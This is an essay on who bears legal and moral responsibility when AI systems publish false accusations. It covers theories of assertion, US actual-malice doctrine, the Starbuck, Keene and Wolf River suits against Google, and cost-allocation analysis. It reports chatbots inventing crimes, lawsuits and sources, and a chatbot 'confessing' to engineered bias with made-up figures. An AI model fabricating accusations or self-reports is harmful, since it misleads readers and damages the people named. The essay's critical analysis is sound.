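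An airline's customer-service chatbot fits much of this description. The airline chose it and put it on its website, and customers use it to find out what the airline will do. It doesn't much matter that no employee believed the answer, because groups often assert things that none of their members believe.

Ludwig gives the example of a chess club choosing a place to meet. The members agree that the library will do if it is central, open at a convenient time, and well equipped, and they vote on each condition separately. A third of them think it is not central, another third think the time is bad, and the rest think the facilities are poor. Each condition therefore passes with two-thirds of the vote. The club announces that the library meets all three conditions, although no member believes that it does.

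Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, also argues that a group can assert something when no member does, but disagrees with Ludwig about where a spokesperson's authority comes from. Lackey imagines a police chief who appoints a woman as spokesperson in a sexist town. Her fellow officers reject the appointment and the public refuses to listen to her, but she still speaks for the department because the chief had the power to appoint her. A spokesperson can also gain authority without being appointed. If a protester keeps speaking to reporters for the group and nobody objects, at some point the protester's statements become the group's.

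Lackey's view makes it harder for a company to deny that its chatbot speaks for it. A company that keeps a chatbot on its website for years to answer questions about the company's policies has given it authority by any normal standard. A disclaimer in the terms of use that the chatbot is not a representative would not obviously remove that authority.

The main objection is that nobody authorised this particular sentence. The chess club's announcement at least followed from its members' votes, whereas nobody at the business-information service decided anything about Firm X.

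Companies can approve statements in advance, however. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department can't disown a fine just because no officer read it, since it adopted the system to issue fines that way. Chirag Arora's 2024 account of proxy assertion relies on a similar general endorsement, and it implies that even talking clocks make proxy assertions for the people behind them.

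Williams and Bayne think this solution covers too few cases. It works for a system that an organisation uses to speak for itself, but someone who asks a general chatbot about mushrooms is not asking what its developer thinks about them. That limit seems correct and useful. A business-information service that sells answers about firms has endorsed its system much as the police department has, but the developer of the underlying model may never have heard of the service.

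They also report a more technical objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A human proxy may read out a script the principal has chosen, or may choose the words, which requires understanding the principal's views and representing them. A chatbot doesn't fit either description well, because nobody wrote its script and it may lack the understanding needed to choose the words itself. The accounts of group assertion face the same difficulty. Townsend summarises Lackey's view as requiring an authorised spokesperson with the right intentions, and Garcia-Godinez treats acting through a proxy as an intentional act to which both the principal and the proxy contribute.

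Strictly speaking, then, a chatbot is probably not a spokesperson, but the comparison may not need to be exact. The purpose of a spokesperson is to let an audience hold a principal to words the principal did not personally speak. Software can serve that purpose if the company offers it as a source of the company's own statements and customers understand it that way.

Ludwig's account of when a principal can disown what its spokesperson says is more favourable to companies. If the spokesperson has some freedom, the principal is committed to the gist of what they say but not to every detail, and it can disown statements that clearly contradict its instructions. The Trump administration, for example, did not stand by its press secretary's claim in 2017 that Hitler had not used chemical weapons.

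By that standard, Air Canada might have been able to disown its chatbot's answer, because the linked page stated the opposite policy. The tribunal still made the airline pay. That makes sense because disowning a statement may change what a principal is committed to from then on, but it doesn't repay a customer who has already relied on the statement. The law of agency similarly holds businesses to what their employees appear to have authority to say, even when they break private instructions.

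Ludwig's treatment of silence is less favourable to them. A principal that knows what its spokesperson has said and could correct it but doesn't will often count as having endorsed it. When the Aachen doctor complained about Google's false answer, Google said it would take no action. After that, Google's claim that the accusation was not its own statement was much weaker, whoever had asserted it before.

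Löhr rejects proxy accounts altogether for advanced chatbots. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that wrongly tells its owner the sun is shining. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon for that statement, although Amazon would be answerable if the device were defective. This Alexa keeps learning from its owner after the sale, so Amazon has little control over what it says.

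The example is persuasive partly because so little is at stake. Few people want a company to apologise for a wrong remark about the weather. But MacIsaac complained that Google had never apologised for calling him a sex offender, and nobody would find that absurd. AI Overviews also do not depend on years of training by one owner. Google runs the system, shows the same kind of summary to everyone and can change how it works. Löhr's argument suits a personal companion better than a search engine.

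*Group Assertions and Group Lies* adds the requirement that a group must explicitly present a claim as true and so commit itself to it. That would rule out impressions a reader merely draws from an answer, but not the overview in the Munich case, which began with "yes" in answer to whether a shop was known for dubious practices.

### Whether the law needs an answer

Much of the law doesn't need a theory of assertion. If a hospital thermometer reads too low and a patient goes untreated, the patient's lawyers need to show that the thermometer was defective or that someone was careless, not that the thermometer asserted anything. A legal claim over Sentence B, "This mushroom is safe to eat", could work the same way.

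Liability for defamation depends mainly on what readers would understand and who put the material in front of them, although defamation sounds more closely tied to assertion. In Monson v Tussauds (1894), a man objected to a waxwork of himself that Madame Tussauds displayed near its Chamber of Horrors after a Scottish jury had found a murder charge against him "not proven". English judges accepted that a waxwork could be defamatory. The figure contained no sentence for anyone to assert, but its placement could suggest that he was a murderer.

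The Munich judges called the AI Overviews Google's own content without adopting a theory of assertion. A court can attribute words to a company even if the company did not assert them in the philosophical sense. Section 552 of the American Restatement likewise refers to supplying information, which a business can do by passing on someone else's report.

Whether anyone made an assertion does matter in some cases. Deceit depends on what the speaker believed, and California's version of negligent misrepresentation involves an assertion, which may be why the Florida pastor's lawyers avoided it. MacIsaac's lawyers used the spokesperson comparison to justify punitive damages, an argument that is weaker if the overview was only a faulty instrument. A company that wants free speech protection for an answer as its own opinion also has a reason to accept that it spoke.

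On Brandom's account, part of asserting something is becoming answerable for it. But someone who says that Google is answerable because it asserted the sentence, and that it asserted the sentence because it is answerable, is arguing in a circle and has given no reason to hold Google responsible. The reason has to come from something else, such as Google's control over the system or its invitation to people to rely on the answers.

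### What would settle the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is factual, and researchers could test it. They could apply the MASK method to ordinary questions about real people and firms, without any pressure to deceive. If most false accusations contradicted what the model consistently said in answer to neutral prompts, the claim that it has no belief to contradict would look much weaker. If its answers to those prompts usually varied, the bullshit account would look more plausible. More work on models' internal activity could show whether the states that track truth also guide a model's answers as beliefs guide a person's.

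Researchers could test the proxy view by showing people the same false sentence about a firm in an airline's chatbot, an AI Overview and a general chatbot, with and without a warning. They could then ask who made the claim and who owes the firm a correction. Kneer's experiment did not test this, because it compared a robot with a human speaker. If people named the airline in one setting and nobody in another, that would support the idea that proxy assertion depends on how a company presents its system.

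The company's instructions to the system, its advertising and its response to complaints could also show whether it meant the system to speak on its behalf. Lawyers can often obtain such records in a lawsuit, although a settlement may keep them private.

No experiment will show whether assertion requires interests, or whether a partial assertion counts as an assertion. Garibay Garcia's *Authority and group assertion* rejects the common division of group assertion into joint statements and statements by spokespeople, so philosophers have not settled even the easier case of human groups. The answer depends partly on what people want the concept for. It may be sensible to say that chatbots assert things when describing how a conversation works, but people who want to know whom Firm X can ask for a correction and compensation need a party able to provide both.

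## What fault means when no person knew the statement was false

Even if a court holds that a company published a false answer, an American plaintiff usually also has to prove fault. Judges developed the tests for fault with people in mind, so they concern what an editor or reporter knew, suspected or should have checked. These tests are hard to apply to an AI Overview, which reaches the reader before anyone at Google has seen it.

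### Why American law requires fault

The requirement began with New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King had bought a full-page advertisement in the New York Times about the treatment of civil rights protesters in the South, and some details were wrong. For example, it said that police in Montgomery, Alabama, had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L.B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of those police, sued even though the advertisement did not name him. Alabama's law was close to the old English rule, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

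The Supreme Court overturned the award. It reasoned that people who criticise officials will sometimes get facts wrong, and that if any mistake could ruin them, they would also keep quiet about true things they might struggle to prove. Officials therefore have to prove actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. The court extended the rule to other public figures in 1967.

In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the US Supreme Court explained what recklessness means. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had given a televised speech in which he read out a union member's false accusations against a deputy sheriff. The Court ruled for St. Amant even though he had not checked the accusations, because the deputy had to show that he "in fact entertained serious doubts" about their truth. This test can favour a person who never thinks about the truth over one who worries about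 it.

The court added that defendants could not win just by testifying that they believed what they said. A jury may infer recklessness if the defendant made the story up, if only a reckless person would have repeated something so improbable, or if there were obvious reasons to distrust the source.

Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) gave private people more protection. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist and implied he had a criminal record. The court noted that private people have not sought public attention and have fewer opportunities to reply. States may therefore let them recover for proven harm if the defendant was negligent. But private plaintiffs must still prove actual malice to win punitive damages or presumed damages, which are compensation without proof of harm.

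The court relaxed that last rule for private matters in Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985). A credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont builder was bankrupt. A 17-year-old student the agency paid to read court filings had confused the builder with one of its former employees. The builder could keep its presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice.

| Plaintiff | To recover for proven harm | To recover presumed or punitive damages |
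|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Private, on a matter of public concern | At least negligence | Actual malice |
| Private, on a private matter | State law decides, and most states require negligence | State law decides |

The builder's case is close to Sentence A, "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state", because a business-information service also gives its answers to a few paying customers. But a fraud settlement with the state sounds more like a public matter than a small builder's bankruptcy does.

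### Whose state of mind counts

A company can know something only through its people, and a defamation plaintiff has to identify the people whose knowledge counts. The New York Times had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement about King. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew it was false, and they had not looked in the files.

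A federal appeals court applied the same rule to Yale University in 2013. A Korean university, Dongguk, had hired a professor with a forged Yale doctorate after Yale mistakenly confirmed the degree. Yale later told reporters, wrongly, that it had never sent the confirmation. Dongguk sued and lost because it could not show that the people responsible for Yale's statements knew they were false or had serious doubts about them.

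This rule helps AI companies. Google has often indexed a page that contains the truth about a person, and sometimes the false overview links to that page. Under Sullivan, having the page does not alone prove that Google knew the overview was false, just as the newspaper's files did not prove that the newspaper knew its statements were false.

Applied strictly, the rule could mean that a company never has actual malice about an AI answer that nobody read beforehand. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists a similar argument for defendants, that hallucinations cannot meet the requirement of knowledge or recklessness because they do not result from human choice.

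That argument is convincing the first time an error appears, but less so once employees know what the system writes about someone and choose to keep running it unchanged. Suppose an editor learns that a columnist has invented three crimes by the same man, then prints the columnist's next column about him without reading it. The editor does not know what the new column says but has an obvious reason to distrust it.

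The error rate matters. If a system invents a crime in one answer out of 10,000, its operators have little reason to doubt any particular answer. But if they know it invents one in a third of its answers about a certain man, they have reason to seriously doubt every answer about him, including future ones. Mark Walters could show only that OpenAI knew its system made mistakes in general, while later plaintiffs say Google knew its system was getting facts about them wrong.

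### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's case in Delaware is the most detailed American test of this idea so far. When Judge Adams refused to dismiss it on 24 July 2026, she assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true, as judges must at this stage.

The dispute began in December 2023, when Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive and other senior staff, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, in February 2024. Later that month the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned.

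Google's legal department received further complaints dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. Starbuck is suing over 22 later outputs, dated from 14 August to 17 October. They included false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor and convicted of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google did not argue that any of the outputs were true.

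A Google spokesperson said that most of the lawsuit's allegations concerned Bard's hallucinations, which the company had addressed in 2023, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). The first point does not apply to the 22 outputs, which all date from 2025. The second could matter a great deal if Starbuck or his lawyers wrote the prompts, because defamation requires publication to someone other than the plaintiff.

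Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. It would be wrong to cite the ruling as though she had.

Judge Adams also applied a very low standard. At this stage, a Delaware plaintiff needs to show only that success is reasonably conceivable, and the judge accepts even vague allegations if they tell the defendant what the claim is. Federal courts require a plausible claim, which is harder to show. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) discusses Delaware's unusually permissive rules as one reason the case continued. Google argued that Starbuck had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, but Adams replied that this standard applies later, when he has to prove actual malice.

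The legal notices show how much the low standard helped him. Neither side had given Adams a copy, so she did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. It was enough for her that the notices might have described the statements in the lawsuit and reached people who could have corrected the system but did nothing.

Google objected that its lawyers are not the people responsible for what its AI writes. Adams would not assume this, because teams manage such systems and there is very little case law on whose knowledge counts. Her caution makes sense, since a company should not be able to avoid knowing about an error by sending all complaints to people who cannot fix it. But if the lawyers never told anyone else, Starbuck may struggle to prove actual malice under the traditional rule.

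Adams also noted that fabricated sources can support a finding of actual malice, and Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented sources. That reasoning works better for human reporters, who know when they have made up a source, than for a model, which may invent one without anyone at the company knowing.

### Can a chatbot testify against its maker?

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is output that Google's AI allegedly generated about itself. According to that output, the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked.

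Google pointed out that Starbuck wanted the court to accept the AI's output on these points while arguing that it constantly generated falsehoods about him. Adams replied that she could not assume its output was always false. On the evidence so far, she thought the AI might be able to count its users, examine its own design and report both accurately. She called the theory of engineered bias "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

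That word also appears in the summary of Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), whose subtitle is about what happens when a chatbot "rats out its maker". In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh calls the supposed admissions red herrings and doubts that an AI's statements about the facts or the law are evidence of either.

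Volokh is surely right that a model's confessions deserve little weight. A model does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and an exact number does not suggest that it looked anything up. For example, ChatGPT gave Frederick Riehl an exact case number for a lawsuit that did not exist. A model also cannot usually remember the decisions its developers made while training it. If someone asks repeatedly whether it is biased, it may confess simply because a confession is a likely way to continue the conversation.

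Gemini allegedly generated a reply to Starbuck describing its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. The reply does not prove that the tendency existed or that Google knew about it, but such replies could still have a more limited use. If follow-up questions reliably made the system withdraw false accusations, that would support Volokh's proposal for rechecking accusations automatically. If employees read the replies and ignored them, their reaction would be evidence of what they knew.

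### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case in Illinois relies more on repeated complaints than on what a chatbot wrote about itself. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In return for a pardon, he went undercover in prison to help the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Apple TV later based the series Black Bird on his memoir.

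In May and June 2025, people who searched for Keene allegedly saw AI Overviews that described him as serving life without parole. One version listed his crime as murdering three women, and another listed his prison as Butner, North Carolina. The system seems to have attributed to Keene the sentence of Hall, the man he helped investigate, who is serving life at Butner. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not support them.

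Keene complained three times, and each time Google allegedly apologised and blamed an AI error. On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let the case continue over three of the four overviews, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). The fourth said that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is much closer to the truth. Like the ruling for Starbuck, this one concerned allegations and did not find Google liable.

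Keene filed an amended complaint a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he is treated as a limited public figure (a public figure on certain subjects) and must prove actual malice. He now alleges that Google failed to take reasonable steps to correct the errors over seventeen months. That sounds more like negligence than actual malice, so he will have to show that Google's staff knew their attempts had failed, or suspected it and carried on.

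Some of his new examples serve this purpose much better than others. On 15 June 2026, almost a year after he had complained about the claim, an overview again described him as serving life without parole in Butner. If Google's staff had accepted that the claim was false, its return is strong evidence that they had not fixed the problem, though not of what they were thinking.

Other overviews in 2026 allegedly described Keene as a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns and was no kingpin. But Google would not learn that these descriptions were also wrong from a complaint that he is not a murderer serving life, especially as he has a past drug conviction.

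The amount at stake is unclear because Keene's complaint gives a minimum of $2.5 million in two places and "$250.000.000", with full stops, in two others. Google had not responded to the new version of the complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Starbuck and Keene face the actual malice standard. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may be able to win by proving negligence. Its case is the closest real example of Sentence A.

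Employees of Wolf River Electric discovered on 2 September 2024 that Google was telling people Minnesota's attorney general was suing their company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. According to the company's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, the first answer the company found cited four sources, none of which supported the claim. Two of them, a press release from the attorney general and a radio station's news report, concerned a 2022 case against other solar businesses and never mentioned Wolf River.

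The complaint describes several customers who left in March 2025. One cancelled a $39,680 contract after he googled the company and saw lawsuits. Another cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had personally assured the customer that Google was wrong. A non-profit withdrew projects worth about $174,000, citing lawsuits involving the attorney general's office.

These cancellations total about $364,000. In a letter to Google, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and it later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The named customers are unusually good evidence that the false statement did harm, but they account for only a small fraction of those figures. To explain the rest, Wolf River would have to show that many other people stayed away for the same reason.

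In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* explains that Google could tell from the $24.7 million letter in March 2025 that the case was large enough to move, but waited until June. The decision therefore did not settle the question of fault.

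Volokh considers the case much stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and can point to lost business. PPC Land reports that Wolf River would need to prove only negligence. That is the usual rule for private plaintiffs, but it may not apply to companies in Minnesota. In Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune (1985), the state's supreme court held that a company suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerned a matter of legitimate public interest in the area where it was published.

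Google could argue that a fraud case by the attorney general would be that kind of matter. But to benefit from the rule, it would have to persuade the court that it is a media defendant. That would be awkward, because Google elsewhere describes its AI search features as merely gathering what others have published.

If negligence is the standard, Wolf River does not need to show that anyone at Google doubted the statement. It can argue that a reasonable company would have checked that a source used to link a named business to a lawsuit mentioned that business. This argument would also help with the cancellations described above, which all came before Google received the lawsuit on 14 March 2025. Unless Wolf River had complained earlier, it cannot blame those cancellations on Google's failure to act after notice.

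Google says it fixed the problem quickly once it knew, but PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced a statement that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. That result would be useful evidence about any business Wolf River lost after it sued Google.

### What a complaint changes

In a 2023 article, *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*, Volokh proposed a way to apply the old fault rules to AI. If someone tells a company that its system is making a particular false and damaging claim, and the company takes no reasonable steps to block it, a court could find actual malice from then on. A private person who can prove a loss could also sue for negligent design, even over harm that happened before anyone complained.

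The first part fits existing law well because it relies on what employees learned and did. It also gives them a reason to read complaints, which is otherwise risky under the rule about whose state of mind counts.

An AI company can receive a complaint about a statement without knowing that the statement is false. In Edwards v. National Audubon Society (1977), a federal appeals court observed that people accused of wrongdoing routinely deny it, so a denial alone need not make a reporter doubt the story. An AI company could make the same argument about the many complaints it receives.

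The comparison is weaker when the accusation has no source. A reporter who hears a denial can weigh it against whatever evidence supported the story. When Google received Keene's first complaint, its staff could check the cited Wikipedia page and see that it did not support the claim. They would then have no obvious reason to believe the accusation over the denial.

A publisher that did not know a statement was false might still be at fault if it refused to look. In Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton (1989), a newspaper accused a candidate for judge of using "dirty tricks". It had not interviewed the most important witness or listened to a tape that might have disproved the story. The Supreme Court accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, even though failure to investigate alone does not. A court could likewise find that a company deliberately avoided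 the truth if it deleted every complaint unread.

### Why correcting one answer may not be enough

Because an AI system writes a new text for each search, an employee who blocks one false answer can leave others in place. Searches about Wolf River Electric, for example, produced several false answers. A search for "Wolf River Electric lawsuit update today" produced an account of a 2022 case that was supposedly still going on. Replacing "update today" with "Minnesota settlement" produced a statement that the attorney general had sued lenders "including Wolf River Electric" and had obtained judgments returning more than $300,000 to consumers. A search about the attorney general suing the company produced a March 2024 lawsuit that actually concerned four lending companies.

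The error can also spread to the sources. A Reddit user repeated the claim about Wolf River in February 2025, and several customers complained to the attorney general after Google's answers allegedly directed them there. A later overview might then draw on real web pages that appear to support the invented claim.

Developers can block a system from writing a name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. This is effective but crude, since it also blocks true answers and affects everyone else with the same name. A second model could instead check each answer about Hood for any suggestion that he had been convicted. That would catch more wordings of the false claim, but the second model could also make mistakes.

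If Google's engineers installed a filter to block the false statement, tested it and honestly believed it worked, a new version of the falsehood would not show recklessness. If they only removed the exact sentence in the complaint, knowing that the system constantly rewrites its answers, it would be easier to infer that they had serious doubts about what it would write next. Repeated complaints help show recklessness because the company learns from each one that its last attempt failed.

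A duty to suppress a false claim in any wording should probably extend to other claims that come from the same confusion. After Keene explained that he was not Larry Hall, Google could reasonably have checked answers about Keene for other details of Hall's life. The complaint is a weaker reason to hold Google responsible for every later exaggeration of Keene's own past.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

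Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested a larger change in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by using software for work that people used to do. They think courts should instead judge conduct by objective standards of how someone should have behaved, and hold responsible the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the programs.

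Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. The actual malice rule exists so that fear of lawsuits does not stop people from discussing public affairs. A program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They therefore think a false accusation by an AI system is more like an injury from a badly designed product than a reckless journalist's story.

The proposal removes the need to find someone who knew the statement was false. Starbuck would not have to prove what anyone in Google's legal department thought, only that Google had failed to reduce a foreseeable risk to a reasonable level. The proposal also prevents a company from improving its legal position by ensuring that nobody reads what its system writes.

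However, the people who adjust the program can be frightened, even if the program can't, and they might train it to avoid discussing politicians' misconduct at all. The Supreme Court worried about a similar danger in Sullivan. A lower court could not drop the actual malice rule for public figures, so this part of the proposal would probably need the Supreme Court's approval. Private plaintiffs already get much of what Ayres and Balkin want, because negligence is an objective standard.

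### Looking at what the programmer knew

Singapore's highest court faced a related question about trading software in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). In April 2017 a technical failure on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its market data. A program used by the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. It argued that B2C2 could not hold the buyers to the trades because they had made a mistake, but under Singapore law this depended on what B2C2 knew about the mistake.

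No one at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening. The majority held that because the program only followed its instructions, the court should look at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote it. He had included a very high fallback price in case market data ran out, but had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake. B2C2 therefore won. One judge, Lord Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

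The majority's approach does not work well for a language model. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price, but no engineer at Google chose to write that Wolf River was facing a lawsuit. A court that looked at the developers' state of mind would usually find that they expected some mistakes but had never heard of the person or business concerned.

The decision is more helpful to plaintiffs in one respect, because the majority considered what the programmer knew up to the time of the trades, as well as when he wrote the code. By analogy, a court could consider complaints that a company received after training its model but before the harmful answer appeared. Lord Mance's approach is closer to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend. Under either approach, the comparison is limited because Quoine was a contract dispute and does not bind American courts.

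### What discovery would have to show

The American cases now depend largely on discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Starbuck's lawyers need the July and August 2025 notices to match the falsehoods in the lawsuit. If the notices described accusations of sexual assault but not a shooting, they would be much better evidence for some of the 22 outputs than for others.

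They also need to find out what happened to those notices inside Google. Emails or internal tickets could show whether the lawyers passed them to anyone who could change the system, whether that person believed Starbuck, and what they did next. An engineer's message that the system kept generating false claims of crimes by him, followed by a decision to do nothing, would come close to proving actual malice. A record of several serious but failed attempts to fix the problem would be evidence against it.

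If Google's logs go back far enough, they could replace the chatbot's claim about 2,843,917 users with a real count. They might also show who entered the prompts. At the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that his side would probably have to identify the two people who had approached him and question them under oath.

The most useful documents for Wolf River may be about Google's errors concerning other people. Google's records might show how often its overviews linked businesses to lawsuits that did not involve them, and what its engineers thought a check would cost. If Google knew that this error was common and had rejected a cheap, effective remedy, Wolf River could make a good case for negligence without proving that anyone knew about the false statement concerning Wolf River itself.

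The public may never see such evidence if companies settle. Meta settled Starbuck's earlier lawsuit over its chatbot in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser. Nina Brown, who proposed using product liability for damaged reputations, told reporters she expects companies to settle the cases they are in danger of losing, according to PPC Land.

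## Which party should bear the cost

Suppose a lawsuit over Sentence A, "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state", shows that nobody knew about the sentence and everyone involved took reasonable care. Firm X has still lost a customer. If no one else has to pay, Firm X bears the whole cost of an error it did nothing to cause. Leaving the loss with Firm X is a choice that needs as much justification as any other.

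### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it can be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary machines, the instructions divide control between the maker and the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

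A learning machine upsets this division. Matthias imagined an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The building's staff did not choose the elevator's behaviour, and the manufacturer couldn't predict it because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

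Sentence A looks like a case of this. But Matthias's elevator keeps learning in the building, while developers usually finish training a chatbot's model before release and can test it first. Matthias also thought that knowing how often elevators perform well doesn't help decide responsibility, since it doesn't guarantee against errors. He may be right about blame, but his argument is less convincing about compensation, because a company that expects 100 false accusations a year can set money aside for them without knowing which firms they will hurt.

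Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has done nothing careless runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck. The parents can ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer. Kiener thinks people are answerable in this way whenever they cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they were not at fault. Several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so the developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that the deployer is answerable too.

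Someone can be answerable for harm without having to pay for it. Kiener accepts that they can answer by showing that they took care, and so avoid liability. A duty to repair the harm needs a further argument, which the legal philosopher John Gardner's work can supply. Gardner argued that when someone fails to act on a reason, they still have reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or make it up to them some other way. Similarly, a company that had good reason not to spread a false accusation, but did, has reason to correct it and compensate for the loss.

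David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that the lorry driver is not answerable at all, because the accident does not reflect his judgement, and Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. A duty to repair seems easier to defend for a company than for the driver, since the company earns money from a system it knows will sometimes produce falsehoods. Still, if several companies are answerable, fairness alone does not determine which of them should pay.

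### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists and many lawyers approach the problem by asking which rule would prevent the most harm at the least expense. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and sank. Judge Learned Hand said that a party should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a $100 precaution would remove a 1% chance of losing $50,000, the expected loss is $500 and skipping the precaution is careless.

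Courts use the Hand formula to judge one party's conduct at a time. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi asked which party could avoid the cost most cheaply. If the law makes this "cheapest cost avoider" pay, that party will compare the costs itself, and a court does not have to work out what a good filter would cost.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two tests work. A business-information service gives 20,000 answers a year that accuse a firm of wrongdoing. A hundred of them are false, and each of those costs its subject $20,000. A foraging app tells people 100,000 times a year that a mushroom is safe to eat (Sentence B), and ten of those answers lead to poisonings that cost $200,000 each. The harm totals $2 million a year in each case. Both businesses use a model built by another company.

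| Precaution (invented figures) | Sentence A: yearly cost | Sentence A: harm prevented | Sentence B: yearly cost | Sentence B: harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filter | $300,000 | $1,200,000 | $350,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Deployer's check | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Caution by every reader | $300,000 | $1,600,000 | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |

For Sentence A, the filter removes poorly supported accusations. Comparing an accusation with its source costs the deployer $10 and a reader $15, because the reader has to find the source first. For Sentence B, the filter makes the model refuse to call any wild mushroom safe, so people lose answers worth $3 each. To check these answers, the deployer pays an expert $20 to look at each photograph. A cautious reader throws the mushroom away and gives up a $3 meal.

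Each precaution for Sentence A would pass the Hand test if it were the only one taken. But the deployer's check saves the most, $1.6 million after its cost, and leaves only $200,000 of harm, so neither of the other precautions would then be worth $300,000. A court that judged each party separately might find all three careless, but under Calabresi's test the cost would fall on the deployer as the cheapest avoider. The deployer stays the cheapest avoider until its check costs more than $25 an answer.

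Readers could also prevent much of this harm, but they have little reason to because Firm X bears most of the loss. Firm X usually can't prevent the error itself because it never sees the answer.

The result is different for sentence B, where the expert check costs more than the harm it prevents, so the app is not careless for doing without it. Caution by readers saves the most, $1.7 million compared with $1.45 million for the filter, and the readers are the ones who would fall ill. But the $1.7 million assumes that every reader throws the mushroom away, and if fewer than about 85% do, the filter saves more. That much caution looks unlikely, since many people in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment followed wrong advice despite a reminder to check it. People may be more careful, though, when their own health is at stake.

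Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the test, asking who is best placed to weigh the costs and act on the result. That favours putting much of the loss for Sentence B on the developer, who, unlike readers, can measure how often the model gets mushrooms wrong. A court could still reduce the award for someone who took an obvious risk.

### Users and source websites

The case for the developer's filter is stronger if many businesses use it. If ten similar services split the $300,000 cost of the filter for Sentence A, each pays $30,000. Adding the filter to the deployer's check would then be worthwhile if it caught just two of the ten false accusations that the staff had missed.

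A user who deliberately provokes a falsehood should usually bear the cost. Someone who keeps prompting a chatbot until it calls a neighbour a thief could prevent the harm at no expense by stopping. If nobody else sees the answer, there may be no harm to compensate.

A user who republishes a falsehood in good faith knows who will read it and can often check it in minutes. Courts punish lawyers who file invented cases for the same reason. It makes sense for such users to pay for the extra harm they cause. But the company should still be liable for harm to its other readers, and for any harm from the republication that it could easily have foreseen.

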